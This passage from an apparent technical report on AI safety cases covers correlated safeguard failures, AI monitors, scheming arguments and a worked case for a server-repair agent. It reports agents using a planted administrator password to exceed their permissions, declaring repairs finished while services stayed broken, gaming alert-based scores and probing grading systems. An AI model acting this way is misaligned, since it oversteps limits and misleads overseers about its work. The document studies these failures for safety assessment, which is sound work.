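Developers often stack several safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this calculation depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they all fail together 10% of the time, and using ten is no safer than using one.

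Real safeguards usually fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers describe this with the beta factor, β, which is the share of failures that have a common cause. For two safeguards that each fail with probability p:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in 1 in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that makes the other fail too, both fail in about 11 in 10,000.

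Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that check an agent's action before it runs, both alone and in pairs. Some were AI models acting as judges, and one was a set of 174 fixed rules. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

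Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the individual miss rates)

By this measure, the two judges count as about 1.3 layers, and the rules plus a judge count as about 2.1. How well a safeguard works alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds. An extra pack of rules cut the rule filter's own miss rate by a fifth but caught no more of the actions that a panel of three judges had missed.

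In goal misgeneralization, distribution shift is the most worrying reason that an agent and its safeguard might fail together. An unfamiliar input that makes the agent pursue a wrong goal may be unfamiliar to the safeguard too. Yang's rule filter missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set from areas that its rules did not target, even though no attacker was trying to fool it.

Safeguards can also fail together when one AI model does several jobs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that models from the same source share blind spots when they write, defend and test software, and that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. A firm can reduce the problem by combining different kinds of safeguard, such as a fixed payment limit, an AI monitor and an accountant. It should test them together on planted errors and count how many get past every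 safeguard.

### Accidents and deliberate adversaries

Payment limits, restricted accounts and separate backups work the same way whatever the agent is trying to do, so they protect against both scheming and an openly pursued proxy goal. Other measures work much better against accidents than against scheming. Checking a random 5% of an agent's work will soon reveal an error it makes every day, but an adversary may need only one unchecked opportunity. Specifying an agent's limits exactly helps an honest agent respect them, but it also shows a schemer what to work around.

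Filters for dangerous commands are another example. Kaya and colleagues built one that blocked every scripted mistake that overwrote a whole table. The restricted accounts had allowed these mistakes. The test favored the filter, since the same people wrote both the filter and the mistakes, but it could still catch careless commands like these in practice. It would offer little protection against an agent looking for gaps, because it has known bypasses.

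An agent can try to get around its restrictions without being an adversary. In one job, agents with restricted accounts had to remove a table that they had no permission to delete. In 127 of 288 trials they tried to log in under guessed administrator names, and the databases refused every attempt. Across all the trials with restricted accounts, the agent saw an administrator password that the researchers had planted in the data in 106 trials, and used it in 24. Most of these agents were trying to make a change that the user had asked for. A safeguard against accidents therefore has to withstand an agent that is determined to finish its job, and the agent should not have access to any usable password.

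Standard tests can miss accidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events. In 92 of them a system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those failures caused real harm. The paper compares the registry with a well-known security benchmark in which an attacker triggers all 1,054 cases, so passing the benchmark gives no direct evidence about whether an agent will go wrong without outside influence. The registry can't provide a failure rate, because it contains only disclosed events.

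### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues tried to build a complete argument of this kind for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company. Over 12 weeks, a small team played safety experts and decision-makers. They first considered letting the whole company use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5, and using DeepMind's scheming-inability case to support this. They found defeaters in that case that they could not resolve, so they restricted the agent to the product development team and added other arguments.

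Their top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code. The team divided the permitted risk as follows:

| Source of harm | Permitted probability | Argument |
|---|---|---|
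| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Mistakes, without malice or scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Left to a separate safety case |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | Developed in the trial |

For scheming that could harm people through the robots' code, the argument has three parts. The first is the inability argument. The second is that physical measures, such as hard limits on the robot's output and safety monitoring that doesn't depend on its software, will prevent injuries even if the code is defective. The third is that code oversight will catch harmful changes before they enter the product. Every change must correspond to an approved requirement and pass several automated checks. Two people also review any change relevant to safety, without seeing the agent's explanation on their first pass. A further check covers all the agent's changes together, in case they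 are harmful only in combination.

An agent that openly pursues a wrong goal doesn't meet the team's definition of scheming, so the harm it does counts as a mistake, and the trial developed no argument about mistakes. The physical measures would still help, because they work the same way whatever caused the defect. Code oversight should catch many such defects too. But a company that copied the case would have to write the part about non-scheming harm itself.

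The team has not yet set the share of harmful changes that oversight must catch. The target could be demanding, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent makes one harmful change, and the physical measures fail to contain 1 in 100 such changes. To keep the chance that the change gets past both safeguards below 1 in 40,000, oversight must catch more than 99.75% of harmful changes, even if the two safeguards fail independently.

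The team's table lists 18 defeaters, most of them unresolved. Some of the most serious concern the parts meant to replace the inability argument:

- The agent may act faster than oversight can respond.
- The properties that make code oversight effective might fail for a shared reason. For example, if the agent helped to build the checking tools, they may all miss the same defects.
- Analysing the agent's changes in combination has no established precedent, so nobody knows how well it should work.
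- The team did not derive the 1 in 10,000 target from anything.
- Employees may change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they get used to the agent. The team thinks that more evidence cannot resolve this.

The team also had no evidence yet that the new controls work, so it changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing and testing the controls. The trial shows how to organise such an argument, but not that ordinary measures can achieve 1 in 10,000.

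Barrett and colleagues want to drop the inability argument from any future version. Eleven of the 18 defeaters target it, and the tests behind it support it only weakly. DeepMind's case also assumed DeepMind's own oversight, which a customer doesn't receive with the model. RobotCorp's limit is a hundredth of the $1 billion threshold used in the review of DeepMind's case. Keeping the argument would make the case incoherent, because it is described as flawed elsewhere in the same document. They also expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models.

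Dropping the scheming-inability argument seems right for RobotCorp. That argument offered no protection against harm the model does openly, and the oversight argument already assumes an adversary that codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer and knows the review process. RobotCorp also doesn't need the scheming-inability argument to back up tests of the model's goals, because its safety case uses no such tests and assumes that the model is misaligned.

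### Validity periods and revalidation

The three-month window limits how long RobotCorp can rely on one round of evidence. If the company renewed the claim every quarter at the same level of risk, the permitted risk would add up to about 1 in 2,500 a year. Three months without an incident would not confirm the claim, because a defect introduced in that time could injure somebody years later.

The claim applies to one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may no longer merge code into the product, only propose it, until the agent passes the tests again. Barrett and colleagues compare this rule with the automotive safety standards ISO 26262 and UL 4600, which impose similar obligations when a manufacturer modifies a system.

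A company can enforce this rule only if it knows when something has changed. While Yang was collecting verdicts from one of the AI judges, 50 of 112 batches were run on a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had handled each call. A company should therefore log the model version on every call, for both the agent and its AI monitors. Jarmak also recommends repeating the permission tests after any change to a role or tool, because a platform can alter what an existing permission allows.

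RobotCorp's rule should also require revalidation when the model receives a new kind of input, even if the model, software and permissions stay the same. This matters for goal misgeneralization because new inputs could expose a proxy goal that the old work never revealed, for instance if the company starts designing robots for hospitals instead of factories.

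## A worked safety case for an AI agent that cannot scheme

Suppose an online shop rents cloud servers and wants an AI agent to keep them running. Monitoring software sends an alert when something goes wrong, such as pages loading too slowly. The agent reads the alert, looks for the fault and repairs it, for example by restarting a program, changing a setting or restoring an earlier version of the software. Every number about the shop and the agent is illustrative.

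The intended goal is to restore the service. In training, the agent earned a reward only when the service worked again, so the reward was correct. But every alert in training also stopped at that moment, and the agent learned the proxy goal "clear the alert" instead.

On the shop's real servers, the two goals can require different actions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment program whose new release gradually uses up memory. Restarting the program may speed it up for a while, but the fault remains until somebody goes back to the previous release. An agent with the proxy goal would stop after the restart. It could also do lasting damage, such as deleting waiting orders to clear an alert that too many are waiting.

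Real agents sometimes behave in a similar way. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an hour to repair a faulty application while simulated traffic continued. In 756 of 3,000 trials, the agent declared the repair finished while the service was still outside its normal limits. More reasoning effort made little difference, and the agents "still declare once the alarm is quiet". They may have just stopped too early, so this doesn't prove that they had learned a proxy goal. Fu and colleagues also note that ITBench, an earlier benchmark, counts a fault as fixed when its alert clears. An agent trained on that score would be rewarded for clearing alerts, and declaring a repair finished on that basis would be specification gaming.

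### The claim and its two calculations

The shop's top claim is that the agent has less than a 2% chance of causing severe harm over the next 12 months. Severe harm means a single event that costs the shop more than $1 million. The claim applies to one version of the model, running on the shop's own servers with a fixed set of tools and handling about one million alerts a year. It excludes harm from people who misuse the agent.

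Unlike the RobotCorp team, the shop can derive its target. It expects a severe event to cost about $5 million, so a 2% annual chance of one costs $100,000 a year on average. That is a tenth of the $1 million a year the agent saves.

The case then splits severe harm into harm through scheming and harm without it. So that the two probabilities can be added, the shop borrows a rule from RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues assign every harm scenario to exactly one branch, and a scenario with several causes goes to the branch of its dominant cause.

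For scheming, the shop uses the three-factor product. It puts the chance that the agent can scheme at 0.01, the chance that it would do so if able at 0.1, and the chance that its scheming would lead to severe harm at 0.1:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 0.01% over the year

For harm without scheming, the shop counts wrong-goal events. These are tasks on which the agent clears the alert and stops, although the service is still broken or the agent has destroyed data. The shop assumes one such event in 100,000 tasks and a 1 in 1,000 chance that any given event becomes severe:

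1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 wrong-goal events a year

10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 expected severe events a year

If the events are independent, the chance of at least one severe event is 1 − e^(−0.01), or just under 1%. If they tend to happen together, the chance is still at most 1%, because the probability of at least one event cannot exceed the expected number of events.

The total is therefore about 1%, and scheming contributes about a hundredth of that. The next table shows what happens when the shop changes one assumption at a time.

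| Change | Through scheming | Without scheming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The agent certainly cannot scheme | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Any one scheming factor is ten times higher | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| The agent certainly can scheme | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Tasks, wrong-goal rate or severe share is ten times higher | 0.01% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Tasks, wrong-goal rate or severe share is ten times lower | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

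Perfecting the inability argument would barely change the total. A tenfold error in any of the non-scheming numbers would push the total far above the 2% limit, so the shop should spend most of its testing budget on those numbers. The inability argument also makes the measured wrong-goal rate more trustworthy, a benefit the table leaves out.

### Evidence for each number

| Number | Illustrative value | Evidence that would justify it |
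|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent can scheme | 1 in 100 | The agent fails tests of stealth and situational awareness with its real tools and memory, even after extra training on similar tests |
| Chance that it would scheme if able | 1 in 10 | No existing method gives strong evidence, so a cautious case uses 1 |
| Chance that scheming leads to severe harm | 1 in 10 | Experts direct the agent to attack a copy of the system, and at most 1 in 10 attempts gets past the safeguards and does severe harm |
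| Tasks a year | 1 million | The shop's alert records, and a limit on how many alerts the agent can handle |
| Wrong-goal rate | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 tests, drawn at random from real alerts, without a wrong-goal event |
| Chance that a wrong-goal event becomes severe | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 planted wrong repairs with all the safeguards running, none of which becomes severe |

The 300,000 tests and the 3,000 planted repairs both come from the 3/n bound.

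A fictional example by Balesni and colleagues shows how a developer could produce the third number. Their agent prepares training data for other models, and a red team makes it try to poison that data. The red team defeats the first two safeguard designs. Against the third, automatic monitoring misses 1% of the attacks, and human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of those it flags, so about 1.5% go undetected. Half of the undetected attacks fail because the agent makes mistakes, which leaves a success rate of about 0.75%. These figures are invented too, but each corresponds to something a tester could count.

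### Three versions of the case

The shop could present the inability argument alone, add behavioural tests, or add both tests and limits on damage.

| Version | What the evidence limits | Chance of severe harm in the year | What a decision-maker may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability alone | Harm through scheming | Anywhere from 0.01% to 100% | Scheming is unlikely to cause severe harm, but the agent may still be unsafe |
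| Inability and behavioural tests | Also the number of wrong-goal events, to about 10 | Nearly 100% if every such event is severe | The agent may work on servers where no single failure could cost $1 million |
| All the arguments | Also the share of wrong-goal events that become severe | About 1% | The agent may work on the stated servers for a year, if the evidence withstands review |

Showing only that the agent cannot scheme gives the shop no reason to let it change anything. The shop could still use the agent as an adviser and have engineers check and carry out the repairs. Most existing systems have no more authority than that. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems based on language models and found that 14 only assist people, six can investigate but not change anything, and two can make changes.

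The behavioural tests must distinguish an agent that restores the service from one that only clears the alert. *Incident-Arena* is a good model. After the agent says it has finished, the benchmark sends fresh traffic for three minutes and measures speed, errors and completed requests. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. An agent that deletes waiting orders would fail these tests. Fu and colleagues confirmed that a correct repair passes each task and that doing nothing fails it.

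The checks after the restart are important because an agent can get a system working without finishing the job. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, but only 80.9% on whether the repair would last and 38.9% on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The cleanup figure comes from just two tasks, so it may not be typical. Gao and colleagues trace the failures to a common mechanism, in which the agent stops at a visible sign of success without checking what remains to be done.

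The shop should also test the opposite case, where the service works again but a faulty alert stays on. An agent with the intended goal would report the faulty alert, but one with the proxy goal might keep changing healthy servers until the alert cleared.

Suppose the agent passes 300,000 of these tests, all in a simulation with artificial faults. The decision-maker can then expect at most about ten wrong-goal events a year, provided real alerts resemble the tests. But the tests don't measure how much damage an event would do, and ten severe events would be far too many.

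In the full version, the shop therefore adds three safeguards. The agent's account blocks the most destructive commands, an engineer responds to alerts, and the agent cannot reach the backups. The shop tests each safeguard separately with planted faults. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 10, so the shop multiplies the three rates and estimates that all three will fail together 1 time in 1,000.

### Attacking the finished case

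Barrett and colleagues began their review of DeepMind's case by trying to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. They also recommend writing counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case may not justify deployment. Anyone who reviews the shop's case this way will find several serious problems.

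The top claim is too broad. It covers any event that costs more than $1 million, but the shop tested only for broken services and lost data. An agent might copy customers' passwords into a log that outsiders can read, or damage a supplier's system, and none of the tests would detect it. The shop can narrow the claim to outages and lost data, but then the decision-maker needs a separate safety case for everything else. Or it can keep the broad claim and add a branch for each missing harm. The existing calculations use about half of the permitted 2%, so the new branches together would have to stay below about 1%.

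The shop's test inputs are unlike real ones because each test had one fault and one alert. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for continuous server operations, describes real alerts as a stream in which many are noisy or redundant. An engineer has to work out which symptoms belong together and whether the service has recovered. Incidents with several faults are especially good at exposing the proxy goal, because repairing one fault may clear an alert while another fault remains. In *Incident-Arena*'s tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials. They declared the repair complete in 549 of those trials but passed only 15.

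A small share of such incidents could defeat the claim. Suppose 1 in 1,000 real alerts is as difficult as the tasks in *Incident-Arena*, and the agent stops too early on a quarter of them, as the agents did in that benchmark. That gives 250 wrong-goal events a year. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming severe, the shop should expect 0.25 severe events a year from these alerts alone, or about a 22% chance of at least one. The true figure might be much lower. Fu and colleagues designed their tasks to be hard, included some weaker models, and say that their results do not establish performance across production systems. But the shop did not test the agent on incidents of this kind, so it has no evidence for a lower figure.

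To fix this, the shop needs tests that are closer to deployment. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence by how the evaluators obtained it. Benchmarks with artificial faults, like the shop's tests, rank below replays of real past incidents. Replays have realistic inputs but can't show how the servers would have responded to a different repair. The highest grade is a controlled comparison on live systems that measures both recovery and harm. The shop can't get such evidence from published work, because neither of the two systems that could make changes had any.

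The shop could start by replaying old alerts, then let the agent propose repairs for new ones while engineers check each proposal and carry it out. At one million alerts a year, collecting 300,000 this way would take about 110 days. Engineers should handle all incidents with several faults themselves until the agent has passed realistic tests on such incidents.

The safeguards depend on one another. The engineer responds to alerts, and the agent's wrong goal is to clear them. If the agent clears an alert while the service is still broken, the engineer may not find out, and nobody will restore a backup until someone notices. The shop missed this because it tested each safeguard separately, with the alerts on. In the worst case, a wrong-goal event disables both the engineer's response and the backup, leaving only the restricted account, which fails 1 time in 10. The expected number of severe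 events is then 10 × 1/10 = 1 a year, or about a 63% chance of at least one. Customers would probably complain before some of these events became severe, but the shop hasn't measured how quickly.

One solution is a separate check that places a test order every minute and calls an engineer if the order fails. The agent must not be able to edit or silence this check. With all the safeguards running, the shop should then plant 3,000 wrong repairs that have already cleared their alerts and count how many become severe. As at RobotCorp, a checking tool that the agent helped to build shouldn't count as independent.

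Automatic undo would add protection and might also improve the agent's ordinary work. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark of live cloud failures, reports a highest repair rate of 78.5% and attributes it to a mechanism that lets the agent undo a failed repair and try again.

The shop guessed its three scheming factors without measurements, so their product, 0.01%, is much less certain than it looks. Suppose its experts would accept anything from 0.01 to 0.2 for the chance that the agent can scheme, 0.1 to 1 for the chance that it would, and 0.1 to 0.5 for the chance that severe harm would follow. The product then ranges from 0.01% to 10%, and at the upper end the top claim is false.

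Numbers from real data can also be misleading. In *InfraBench*, an AI judge flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands (0.16%) as risky, but Gao and colleagues warn that this is not a calibrated risk rate. The records don't show that the judge reviewed every command, and 22 of the 27 flags were for attempts to inspect the benchmark's grading system.

The shop should label each number as measured, estimated or assumed, give a range, and check whether the claim still holds at the pessimistic end of the ranges. If it doesn't, the shop needs better evidence or stronger safeguards. For example, if attack tests reduced the upper end of the last scheming factor from 0.5 to 0.04, the worst case for scheming would be 0.2 × 1 × 0.04, or 0.8%. Adding the 1% from other harm would bring the total to about 1.8%, just within the limit.

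A model update can invalidate the whole case. Suppose the developer replaces the model after three months, and the new version has ten times the wrong-goal rate. The expected number of severe events for the year becomes 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.0775, which is about a 7.5% chance of at least one. The new model might also be better at scheming or at recognising tests, so the shop can't reuse the old model's inability evidence either.

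The shop should therefore follow RobotCorp's revalidation rule and let the new version only propose repairs until it passes the tests. But if the developer releases a new version every two months and the shop needs 110 days of live alerts, it will never finish testing one version before the next arrives. It could ask the developer to keep the old version available or rely more on its safeguards. With only 30,000 clean tests, or about 11 days of alerts, the bound on the wrong-goal rate rises to 1 in 10,000, which allows 100 events a year. The non-scheming risk stays at about 1% if no more than 1 in 10,000 of those events becomes severe. Showing this would take about 30,000 planted repairs, but the shop could reuse most of the results for later models, as long as the safeguards stay the same and new models don't fail in new ways.

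### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does the top claim state the harm threshold, the system version, the setting and the end date?
2. Does the evidence cover every kind of harm in the claim, including harm without scheming?
3. Do the tests include situations in which the proxy goal and the intended goal require different actions?
4. Did the testers draw these situations from real use, including cases with several faults at once?
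5. Did they test all the safeguards together, under the conditions that a wrong-goal event would create?
6. Which numbers did somebody measure, and does the claim still hold if the others are at the pessimistic end of their ranges?
7. Which changes end the claim, and what may the agent do until it passes new tests?
8. Who has accepted the remaining doubts, and did that person see an estimate of the risk?
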